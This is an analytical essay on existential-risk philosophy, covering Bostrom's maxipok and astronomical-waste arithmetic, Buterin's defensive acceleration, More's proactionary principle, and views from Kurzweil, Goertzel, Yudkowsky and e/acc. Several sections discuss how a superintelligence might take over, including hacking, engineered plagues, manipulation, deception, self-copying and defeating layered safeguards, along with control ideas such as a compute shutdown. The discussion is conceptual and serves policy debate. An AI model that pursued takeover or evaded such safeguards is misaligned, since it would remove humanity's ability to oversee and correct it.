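Bostrom summed up his priorities in a rule of thumb he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. Maxipok can lead to the opposite choice from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, though the two are easy to confuse.

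Suppose a government can spend its money either on a year-long festival or on preventing engineered plagues. Humanity has an 80% chance of an okay outcome with the festival and an 85% chance with the plague defences. Extinction is the worst case either way, since no policy can remove every risk. Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. Extinction after the festival is slightly better than extinction after a year of high taxes, so maximin favours the festival. Maxipok favours the plague defences because it maximises the chance of an okay outcome. Bostrom makes the same point about maximin when he says it would have everyone start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

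One weakness of maxipok is that it treats all okay outcomes alike. Someone following it would choose a 90% chance of a barely acceptable future over an 89% chance of a wonderful one, which seems wrong. Bostrom's broad definition of disaster helps a little, since a future that wasted nearly all of humanity's potential would not count as okay. He also presented the rule as a guide to setting priorities and accepted that people have other moral aims.

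The rule also doesn't help estimate probabilities. Two people who follow maxipok can disagree completely about AI if one thinks a pause would make an okay outcome more likely and the other thinks it would hand the technology to a dictator.

### The price of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, published in *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom tried to show how much good could be lost by taking longer to reach the stars. Their energy now goes unused, but a civilisation with advanced technology could use it to support an enormous population. Each year of delay therefore means a year's worth of good lives that are never lived.

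He made the calculation for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold

10¹³ × 10¹⁰ = 10²³ people at a time.

If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10²³ potential lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay loses about thirty trillion lives. Bostrom rounds this to more than ten trillion. His count is conservative because it assumes people will still have biological bodies. If computers could run human minds, he thought the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives per century, a million billion times as many.

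Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that extinction would lose all the lives, while delay loses only the first few. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

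The basic arithmetic is short. If the future could last a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so an extra percentage point of probability is worth about as much as ten million years of the future itself. To be more exact, let p be the chance of reaching that future, T its length in years, Δ the improvement in the chance and d the delay. The longest delay worth accepting is the one that leaves the expected number of good years unchanged:

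p × T = (p + Δ) × (T − d), which gives d = T × Δ / (p + Δ).

Since p + Δ is a probability, it can't be greater than 1, so d is at least 10 million years. The justified delay is longer when survival is less certain. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% would justify a delay of almost 20 million years.

Bostrom's formula also implies that, starting from an even chance of survival, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved that chance by at least one in 200 million. Nobody can predict a policy's effect on human survival nearly that precisely. The calculation is therefore mainly a reason to ignore the benefits of speed and ask only which policy is safer. It can also count against delay, as it would if a ten-year pause in AI research started a war that made extinction slightly more likely.

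Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean what extinction would destroy. The online encyclopaedia entry *astronomical waste* suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping Bostrom's phrase for the value lost through delay.

### What the calculation assumes

Bostrom's argument assumes that the value of good lives adds up, so that twice as many are twice as good. This is a form of the impersonal view, on which possible future lives also count and their never existing is a loss. On a person-affecting view, only the effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter. The trillions of people who might never be born then no longer count, and delay looks much worse because people alive now would die waiting. Bostrom discussed this possibility in 2003 and returned to it in a 2026 paper.

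Bostrom pointed out that his argument doesn't require a future's value to rise in exact proportion to the number of lives in it. Some of what makes a future good, such as its variety, might stop growing once the population is large enough. He thought his conclusion would hold as long as a significant part of the value kept growing with the number of lives. Even a firm ceiling on value wouldn't make delay worse relative to extinction, since a civilisation with billions of years to spare would reach the ceiling anyway. But it would stop the far future from outweighing everything else, including the interests of people alive today.

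The calculation also assumes that a life in the distant future is worth as much as one today, and that the future will be extremely long. The next table shows the results of the same reasoning under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the future | Longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of survival from 50% to 51% |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years, and later lives count fully | About 20 million years |
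| It lasts ten thousand years, and later lives count fully | About 200 years |
| Every year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction that nobody can remove | About 20 years |
| Later lives count 1% less for each year that passes | About 2 years |

Discounting future lives makes the biggest difference. Bostrom wrote that his argument could accommodate some discounting, but this is true only if the rate is tiny or falls over time. At a steady 1% a year, the justified delay shrinks from millions of years to about two. He has good reasons to reject that rate, though. It would make a life a thousand years from now worth about one 23,000th of a life today, and it is hard to see why a person's birth date should matter so much. Economists often discount future income because they expect later generations to be richer and to need an extra pound less, but that doesn't make those generations' lives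 less valuable.

The length of the future is more uncertain. It can be very long only if the danger eventually passes, because even a small yearly chance of extinction becomes almost a certainty over a million years. Settling other star systems might make people safer, since no single war or virus could then reach everyone, though a hostile superintelligence might still follow them. People who expect existential risk to stay high for ever should therefore give less weight to Bostrom's calculation than people who expect it to fall after a few dangerous centuries.

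The case for caution doesn't always depend on such large numbers. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and that a pause would cut this to 10%. Even with a discount rate of 1% a year, that improvement would be worth almost twelve years of delay. At that level of risk, people can favour a pause without relying on estimates about the Virgo Supercluster. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to assume a very long future to justify the same pause.

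### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Putting safety first leaves open what to do about a particular technology. Bostrom thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it. An imperfect ban can be enough for some dangers. The ozone layer, for example, can still recover if a few factories go on making chemicals that damage it. But one person could end human life by releasing a self-replicating machine able to eat the biosphere, so a ban on such machines would have to work perfectly.

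Bostrom's answer was differential technological development. Every technology might still be developed eventually, but the dangerous ones would come later, after people had prepared defences against them.

Nanotechnology was his main example. He thought a destructive machine the size of a bacterium would be considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, so the normal course of research would leave a period in which attackers had the weapon and nobody had the shield. Working on the shield early and keeping the weapon from spreading would both shorten that period. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective clothing and sensors, and as much delay as possible in the development of biological weapons. (As a last resort, he was also willing to see countries use force against one that refused to control a technology of this kind.)

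Bostrom considered a technology that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, or an advantage if the countries developing it were "responsible". Part of the policy therefore depends on someone judging which governments deserve trust, and governments tend to judge themselves favourably.

### Superintelligence, sooner or later

In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies worth having early. He admitted that it was dangerous, but he thought people would have to face the danger "at some point no matter what". If it came early, it could reduce other risks by advising on policy and speeding up work on defences against nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan also put superintelligence before nanotechnology, but Bostrom drew up no timetable and didn't tell anyone to evade the law.

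He also recommended pursuing intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence by biological or technical means), information technology and surveillance "as vigorously as possible". In a footnote, he acknowledged that cleverer people can be better at doing evil. He also acknowledged that dictators can misuse surveillance, and to guard against this he wanted citizens to be able to watch the agencies that watch them. The footnote doesn't mention that greater intelligence might help somebody build a dangerous AI sooner.

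A simple calculation shows what his case for early superintelligence depends on. Let q be the yearly chance of extinction from everything else, r the chance that superintelligence kills everyone when it arrives, and t the number of years until then. If a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks, the chance of survival is

(1 − q)ᵗ × (1 − r).

If r is the same whenever people build it, each year of waiting only adds risk. But preparation might lower r. Suppose q is 0.1% and r is 20% today. Waiting ten years would reduce the chance of survival by about 1% of its value, so it is worthwhile if research during that decade brings r below about 19.2%. That is a modest target for anyone who thinks alignment research is useful at all. Someone who thinks such research is hopeless until powerful systems exist, or who expects nuclear war within a few decades, could still reasonably prefer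 the earlier date.

In 2002, Bostrom gave badly programmed superintelligence a short paragraph, with the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is almost entirely about how a superintelligent machine might come to exist and whether its makers could control it. In it, he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and said that people were not ready for superintelligence and would not be for a long time.

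In the book, Bostrom distinguishes between risks that build up for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroid impacts, and risks that come with a single step, such as switching on a superintelligence. Building a superintelligence early would shorten the time people are exposed to the risk of asteroids, but it would leave less time to prepare for switching it on. In 2014 Bostrom still thought superintelligence could protect people from other technologies, but his first priority had become working out how to control it before it arrived.

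### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later developed a version of Bostrom's idea. Fortune (2023) reported that his essay *My techno-optimism* was a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay can be very harmful. But he made an exception for AI, which he described as a new type of mind that might overtake humans. He wanted people to choose the direction of progress as well as its speed.

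He called his programme defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation, and he acknowledged its roots in earlier work on differential technological development. The essay covers physical, biological, computer and information defence. For example, he wanted towns to be able to survive without long supply chains, because he thought broken supply chains would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. As an example of information defence, he admired Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post only when users from different political sides approve the correction.

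Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly on decentralisation. Bostrom was prepared to rely on responsible countries and improved surveillance, while Buterin fears whoever would control them. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that people tend to end up ruled by the strongest where attack is easy. Better protective technology can make police powers less necessary. If cities filter their air and laboratories can make vaccines within weeks, for instance, governments have less reason to order people to stay at home.

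Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket devices that can detect the virus in the air, and any modern hospital can make the vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because air filters have already slowed the virus, these precautions are enough to bring the number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies away without compulsion. The scenario depends on fairly ordinary equipment, which makes it easier to believe than Bostrom's worldwide shield against nanotechnology.

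The approach has attracted some practical support. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that has interviewed Buterin about d/acc, told its listeners about a start-up programme for defensive technology run by the investor Entrepreneur First.

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who said that good defences might take half a century to build, while human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. If so, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow down the dangerous ones. Bostrom's original definition included both. In his 2023 essay, Buterin wrote little about slowing anything down beyond a general appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and he tried to fill that gap in 2025.

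Buterin first proposed making people legally liable for harm done by AI. Most discussion of liability concerns those who use, supply or develop an AI system. He suggested adding the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security. He admitted that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

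If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, and no one could authorise only some of the chips. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. But he regards both liability and the cut as temporary measures, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The extra time would be useful only if people spent it building defences.

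In the long run, Buterin wants superintelligence to be a close combination of people and machines. Developers would build AI as a tool for now, and later connect it more and more tightly to people through devices that read brain signals. He thinks an arrangement in which ordinary humans give orders to far cleverer machines can't last, and compares it to an eight-year-old owning an adult slave who has plenty of time to talk the child into signing a release. But he also expects competition to favour civilisations that let machines take the lead, which is a difficulty for his own solution, because the same competition might favour combined minds that rely less and less on their slow human part.

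### When offence and defence advance together

Both programmes require people to tell protective technology from dangerous technology, and the same research often produces both. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers published their results, so anyone hoping to make human smallpox deadlier could learn from them. A funder who wanted to support harmless pest control would have had no reason to reject the project.

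AI safety research has the same problem. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. This made chatbots better behaved and also much more useful, which encouraged companies to invest in more powerful ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the related case of copying human minds onto computers. This might be a relatively safe route to superintelligence, but the brain research it requires could first help engineers build a brain-like AI that nobody understood.

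Buterin replies that a distinction can be useful even if its boundaries are blurred. Nobody can define exactly where freedom ends, for example, but people still have good reason to want more of it. His reply is fair for technologies that clearly favour either defence or attack. An air filter protects against every airborne disease and is almost useless as a weapon. The reply is less helpful for a program that finds security flaws, since a defender can use it to repair them and an attacker can use it to break in.

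A project can do some harm and still be worthwhile if it helps safety more than it helps capability. Suppose alignment researchers need ten more years and superintelligence is eight years away. A project that saves the researchers three years but brings superintelligence forward by one would allow both to arrive in year seven. If alignment instead needs 30 years, the same project would cut that to 27, but people would face superintelligence a year earlier with the problem far from solved. Differential development works best when safety is only slightly behind. Yudkowsky thinks safety is very far behind, so he sees little hope in differential development without a halt.

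Buterin's defences have another limit when the attacker is a superintelligence. He asks how an AI could take over the world and matches each answer with a remedy: computer security in case it hacks people's machines, biological defence in case it makes a plague, and better public information in case it manipulates people. These defences offer less protection if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a superintelligence could win by a method nobody has thought of. They are much more useful against human terrorists, or AI systems only a little more capable than the defenders, because such attackers are likely to use known methods and would have to get past improved defences.

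## Transhumanists who put the freedom to innovate first

Bostrom, Buterin and Yudkowsky all want somebody to decide that certain technologies should wait. Max More accepts that some may have to wait, but he would require whoever wants a delay to prove it is needed. He hopes for longer lives and greater intelligence as much as they do, and he thinks supporters of caution overlook the people caution harms. Drug regulators have more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than blocking a good one, because the victims of a dangerous drug and their families can complain, while patients who die without a good drug never learn that it would have saved them.

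### The proactionary principle

More worked out his alternative after a summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004. Natasha Vita-More chaired it, and the keynote participants included the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. They discussed the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties had adopted. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More makes six complaints against it:

1. It assumes the worst case for a new technology, while assuming that doing without the technology can't lead to disaster.
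2. It draws attention away from established dangers, such as infection and famine, towards harms that may never happen.
3. It treats restrictions as harmless, although they can slow economic growth, and people with lower living standards tend to have worse health.
4. It ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that almost all the dangerous chemicals people are exposed to are natural ones.
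5. It puts the burden of proof on innovators, who already look reckless beside the "responsible" advocates of precaution.
6. It conflicts with the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares precaution to an injunction that no court has examined.

These complaints are strongest against the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent and doesn't require the possible harm to be serious. They are weaker against the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures, so costs must be considered. Although More recognises the difference, he considers every version biased against progress. He thinks that if earlier generations had applied the principle widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity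 or X-rays.

Cautious transhumanists can accept much of this. Yudkowsky shares More's view of drug regulation, and Bostrom also dislikes rules that settle the burden of proof in advance. But Bostrom's objection applies to More too, who settles it in advance in favour of innovation. The appeal to common law is also less convincing for AI than for pesticides. A lawsuit can't cost a company more than everything it owns, so the threat of one gives it too little reason to avoid a far larger disaster, and extinction would leave nobody to sue or compensate.

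### A ban on superintelligence, clause by clause

The first draft had seven parts, and the version More posted in 2005, also called *The Proactionary Principle*, has ten. A worldwide ban on building superintelligence would fit some of those ten parts well and others badly.

| Clause of 2005 | What counts against a ban | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guard the freedom to innovate | Supporters of the ban bear the burden of proof | Nothing |
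| 2. Use objective methods | Frightening stories are not evidence | AI companies are not disinterested judges of their own products |
| 3. Be comprehensive | The benefits people would lose must be counted | So must alternatives, such as narrower AI for medical research |
| 4. Be open to all affected parties | Patients hoping for cures deserve a say | So do the billions who never agreed to the risk |
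| 5. Simplify | Inspecting every large data centre is complicated | The rule itself is simple |
| 6. Set priorities | Immediate, proven and more certain threats come first | Irreversible harms come before temporary ones |
| 7. Keep measures proportionate | The danger must have a significant probability | Extinction is extremely severe, and nobody could adapt to it |
| 8. Respect trade-offs | People differ in how much risk they will accept | Nobody can take this risk for themselves alone |
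| 9. Treat risks symmetrically | Deaths from ageing matter as much as deaths from AI | A 1% risk from AI deserves as much effort as a 1% risk from an asteroid |
| 10. Revisit decisions | A permanent ban fails | A temporary ban with a review date passes |

Supporters of a ban have their best argument in clause 7, which allows restriction when the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". The clause also requires decision makers to discount a harm if people could adapt to it, but people couldn't adapt to extinction. More doesn't say what probability is significant, but the answer should surely depend on the harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and an airline that crashed one flight in a hundred would lose its licence. A follower of More who put the risk from superintelligence that high would have trouble explaining why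 clause 7 didn't apply.

Clause 6 is harder to satisfy because it puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and nobody can prove beforehand that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that applied this rule strictly would never address an existential risk, because there would always be some proven disease to deal with first. But the clause also calls for the measure with the highest expected value, which can give the opposite answer. Suppose a government can either cure a disease that will certainly kill a million people or reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The cure would save a million lives, while the other measure would save eight million in expectation, even without counting future generations. More doesn't say which rule should prevail. The preference for proven threats was a separate principle in 2004 but only one of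 several considerations within a clause by 2005, so he may have come to give it less weight.

The burden of proof in clause 1 can also be read in two ways. If it means only that a government should leave a technology alone when the arguments are evenly balanced, a supporter of a ban could meet it with good estimates. If it requires proof of actual harm, nobody could meet it until the harm had happened. More's demand for careful forecasting suggests the first reading, since forecasts would be pointless if only past harm counted.

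The review clause seems to favour temporary restriction, because a government can lift a mistaken ban but can't undo an extinction. More's supporters could reply that bans are harder to lift than they look, since the agencies that enforce them acquire staff, budgets and allies. That is a better reason to write an expiry date into the law than to risk extinction.

### More on AI since 2023

More applied his approach to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. David Wood, a futurist who shares his hopes for AI, published a critical reply. As Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, explains, the essay borrows a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan. For AI to destroy humanity, it would have to have real intelligence, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Multiplying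 the probabilities of all eight gives a small number. If each condition has an even chance of holding, independently of the rest, the result is

(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

The result is very sensitive to the estimates. If each condition has a 90% chance, the product is 43%. The conditions also depend on one another, since an AI with real intelligence is more likely to be able to plan, improve itself and deceive people. If real intelligence has a 50% chance, and each of the other seven has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 24%. Some of the conditions aren't necessary. Several AIs could cause a catastrophe together, and one that was powerful enough wouldn't need to deceive anybody.

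Wood himself objects that AI could go wrong in many different ways. Its makers might design it badly, criminals might hack it, or it might interact with other AIs in ways nobody foresaw. Avoiding one danger doesn't prevent the rest, so he wants to add their probabilities. (This is roughly right when they are small. Four independent dangers with a 5% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one happens, close to the sum of 20%.) In a comment under Wood's post, More admitted that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up not doing it for his own list of obstacles to disaster. He still thought such lists mostly suited the scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of risks from AI.

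Wood also objected to More's claim that precautionary regulation prevents learning by forbidding trial and error. Like Bostrom, he distinguished recoverable harm from ruin, and he wanted regulators to treat them differently. More's principle allows for this distinction because it gives priority to irreversible harms, but his argument for learning by experiment applies only to recoverable ones.

More rejected the suggestion that he wanted AI as fast as possible. His essay proposed insurance, product recalls and holding the creators and users of AI liable for harm, and he pointed out that these would slow development compared with doing nothing. He mainly opposed a central government department for AI. He argued that such agencies have poor incentives and that the industries they oversee often capture them. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he regards as a classic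 case of harmful regulation. The example is awkward for both sides, since people who think nuclear power could have replaced coal see the agency's strictness as a serious mistake, but its record also shows that a government can hold back a commercially promising technology for decades.

In 2025 More began a series on the Singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with the essay *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*. He expects a surge of progress, not an explosion, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. The first argument is a good reason to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but it is less reassuring about the danger Yudkowsky describes, because an AI that could copy itself onto other computers wouldn't have to wait for companies to reorganise.

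### Kurzweil's confidence in the market and in merging

Kurzweil is more optimistic about timing than More. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports an October 2025 lecture in which he forecast "longevity escape velocity" by about 2032. From then on, each year of medical progress would give people at least another year of life, starting with those who take the most care of their health. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged fully with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold.

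Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, gives several reasons for thinking the development of superintelligence will go well. He argues that each step towards it has to find acceptance in the market, so companies have strong incentives to build AI that benefits people. He also argues that AI will reflect human values, because it grows out of the human economy and "will *be* us", and that it will help people deal with the dangers it creates. He recalls that most people around him in his childhood thought nuclear war almost inevitable, yet humanity refrained from it.

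Customers are good at rejecting products that visibly fail, but much worse at detecting a fault that appears only once a system has become powerful, which is the kind Yudkowsky expects. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, because physicists understand how bombs work and bombs have no goals. It also relies on evidence from a world that survived, and if everyone had died, nobody would be left to draw the opposite lesson.

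The merger may also come too late. Kurzweil has long forecast human-level AI for 2029, but he expects devices connecting brains to computers in the 2030s. If he is right about both dates, very capable AI will exist for several years while hardly anyone has merged with it.

Kurzweil concedes that people won't be able to fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them, and that military rivalry could lead countries to neglect alignment. He describes himself as "cautiously optimistic" and supports international agreements and research on making AI honest. But he thinks it very difficult to restrict AI's basic capabilities usefully, so he puts his trust in better institutions and in spreading the power of AI widely.

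### Goertzel's reply to the 2025 book

Ben Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky about this for a quarter of a century. In 2000, Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company, Webmind, to persuade him to slow down, or at least to think hard about safety. Goertzel recalls in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that, on the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel later served as head of research at Yudkowsky's institute and left on friendly terms without changing his mind.

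Goertzel agrees that nobody can rule out AGI causing human extinction, but he objects to concluding from this that it almost certainly will. He says a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, whereas developers will start from human values and give their systems the purpose of serving at least some humans. This is a fair reply to the claim that only a tiny proportion of possible goals are safe. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, in which the training itself causes the problem.

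He also thinks intelligence and good values tend to go together. His first piece of evidence is that mammals are cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans can sympathise with a wider range of creatures than other mammals can. But mammals feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection favoured kindness in them for reasons that don't apply to machines. Octopuses, which are also clever, often eat one another. Goertzel's other evidence is that developers can shape the behaviour of language models through training. That gives some grounds for hope, but he thinks language models lack the design that human-level AI needs, so their good behaviour may be weak evidence of how the systems he has in mind would behave.

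Goertzel proposes that thousands or millions of people develop and govern AGI together. He compares this to open-source software, which is often safer than secret software because more people can find its faults. Decentralisation would make it harder for one company or government to control the technology, but it would also give more people the chance to make a fatal mistake. If 100 independent projects each had a 1% chance of producing an AI that tried to take over, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Whether this is worse than a single project with a 10% chance depends on whether the other 99 AIs could stop the bad one. Goertzel's proposal works only if they could, and the open-source comparison doesn't show this, since programmers usually have time to repair a fault after finding it.

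He thinks a halt is almost impossible, and fears that attempting one would drive research underground or hand control to a small elite. He is more worried about the years before superintelligence, when AI may destroy jobs faster than new ones appear. Countries too poor to pay everyone a basic income could then face terrorism or authoritarian crackdowns, and AI would develop under those conditions.

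One of Goertzel's readers corrected his claim that Yudkowsky and Soares call beneficial AGI impossible. They object to building superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Goertzel isn't using those techniques for his system, Hyperon, which he designed for self-understanding and moral reflection. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that today's language models are a poor foundation, though Goertzel thinks his alternative is worth building now.

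### The debate of January 2026

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated these issues online on 9 January 2026. Stellar Moments' summary is unsigned and may confuse two of the opening speakers, but it matches Mindplex's partisan account on the main arguments and is more detailed.

When More asked whether the warning applied only to current methods, Yudkowsky extended it to any black-box superintelligence. He didn't think learning to read such a system's thoughts would be enough. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

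Max More found the book's scenarios convincing as stories but not as proof. He saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people, since some might make trade-offs or settle for good-enough results. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is as dangerous as an AI with one. Bill Gates, he said, wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars. This reply answers More's point about trade-offs better than his point about variety, because if even a few powerful AIs cared about people, they might protect them. But companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may well share the same faults.

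More also argued that language models were running out of good training data and might never lead to superintelligence. The models have kept improving quickly since then, and even if he is right, the danger would come from a later kind of AI instead.

Vita-More recommended "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences of AI systems and expect the same in return. She reasoned that all relationships need some slack, and that people stop trading with someone who takes every last coin. Her Human+ AI Project describes the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, as a weak foundation for forecasts because it leaves out feedback and oversight and treats a possibility as inevitable. The objection about inevitability is reasonable, but her model of trade works only as long as each side has something the other needs, and a superintelligence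 might eventually need nothing from people.

Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky. He accepted that nobody could prove a complicated AI perfectly safe, but thought that several imperfect safeguards together might be good enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If five independent safeguards each stop 90% of failures, then only

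0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

gets through all of them. This works well in aviation, where the causes of failure aren't trying to find the holes. A superintelligence might be. If it discovered one trick that worked against all five safeguards, having five would be no better than having one.

Even independent safeguards would let about ten failures through in a million attempts. Sandberg conceded that layers of safeguards would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. Yudkowsky replied that the title of his book isn't that AI "might maybe possibly kill you". He wants a method that people know will work, because he expects the first serious failure to be the last. If early failures are instead small enough to survive, adding layers is sensible, because each failure would show engineers where to add another. Sandberg placed AI somewhere between nuclear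 weapons, which he thought needed control from above, and computer viruses, which he thought antivirus companies and friendly hackers could keep in check without it.

Yudkowsky also conceded that he has "some hope" for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they have become smarter. Mindplex describes him as sceptical about merging with AI or using it to improve human minds. The two views are compatible if he prefers enhancement that doesn't depend on AI. He had become more pessimistic about designing AI from scratch so that its makers can understand it, after watching how people handled the systems they already had.

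Yudkowsky suggested that if a country broke a treaty against building AI, the United States and China could bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. Max More feared that preventing AI everywhere would require a global authoritarian regime.

Yudkowsky told the others that their differences were about predictions, not values. This fits his argument with Sandberg, which would largely disappear if they agreed on how many failures humanity could survive. It is less true of his dispute with More, because someone who cares more about liberty would demand a higher risk of extinction before accepting a worldwide ban, even if they agreed with Yudkowsky on every forecast. Values matter even more in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, whose writer opposes any ban on such research and believes that creating "superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic destiny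 and duty. More's principle doesn't support that view, because it requires people to count a technology's costs as well as its benefits.

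## Accelerationist techno-optimism and how it differs

Max More wants people to weigh a technology's costs against its benefits. Accelerationists have already concluded that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. They disagree among themselves about who benefits. The investor Marc Andreessen expects faster growth to make people richer and healthier. The physicist Guillaume Verdon thinks the growth of intelligence is good whether or not the intelligence is human. A smaller group would be content for AI to replace humanity altogether.

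### The argument from physics

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when an anonymous account called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says he had seen pessimism about technology spread online and wanted to start "a movement of viral optimism". He thinks that people who expect a better future make it more likely. This is often true of founding a company, but some questions about technology, such as whether a parachute will open, don't depend on anyone's confidence.

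In July 2022 Verdon and a co-founder known only as bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the movement's theory. They start with the origin of life and rely on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, in which matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Chemicals in a sunlit pond, for example, might come to capture sunlight, and those that copied themselves would capture more. Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards the organisations that use them best. They conclude that the universe favours larger and cleverer civilisations, and that people should follow its "will".

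The physics supports less than this. Verdon and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together several separate results. The most relevant one, which the chemist Gavin Crooks proved, compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

P(process) / P(reverse) = eˢ

Here S is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces, measured in suitable units. If S is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For a breaking egg, the ratio is so large that nobody has ever seen an egg unbreak. But the equation doesn't imply that an egg is more likely to break than to stay in its box. Verdon and bayeslord need to compare two different futures, and that also depends on how easily each one can begin. A log in a dry shed would give off a lot of heat if it burned, but it can lie there for a century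 if nobody lights it.

Even if the tendency is real, it doesn't give anyone a reason to help it along. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. A reader who commented under the post made the same objection by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil, and who spends the appointment explaining the nitrogen cycle. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Verdon wants more life and the doctor accepts less. But even an accurate account of the nitrogen cycle wouldn't be a reason to let her die.

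Defenders of e/acc sometimes reply that cultures which value growth will outcompete the others, so their values will last. That is a prediction about which values will spread. Slave-owning empires outcompeted their neighbours for centuries, and few people think this made slavery right.

Verdon told Fridman that the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely, "and we can make it so". His argument depends on both claims, because a movement to accelerate the growth of intelligence would have nothing to do if that growth were certain to happen at the same pace whatever people did. But people have a choice if they can slow it down, and they then need to know whether the faster option is better for anyone.

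### The argument from variety

Verdon and bayeslord have a better argument for leaving technology to the market. It uses the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose half of an economy is made up of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 6%. Average growth starts at 4% and rises by about 0.04 percentage points after a year, because the faster firms become a larger share of the economy. If every firm grew at 4%, the average would not change.

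Regulation tends to make firms more alike, which Verdon and bayeslord think slows adaptation. They think officials can't make up for this by choosing the best firms themselves, because an economy is too complicated for anyone to model. They add that a central authority has no protection against corruption at the top.

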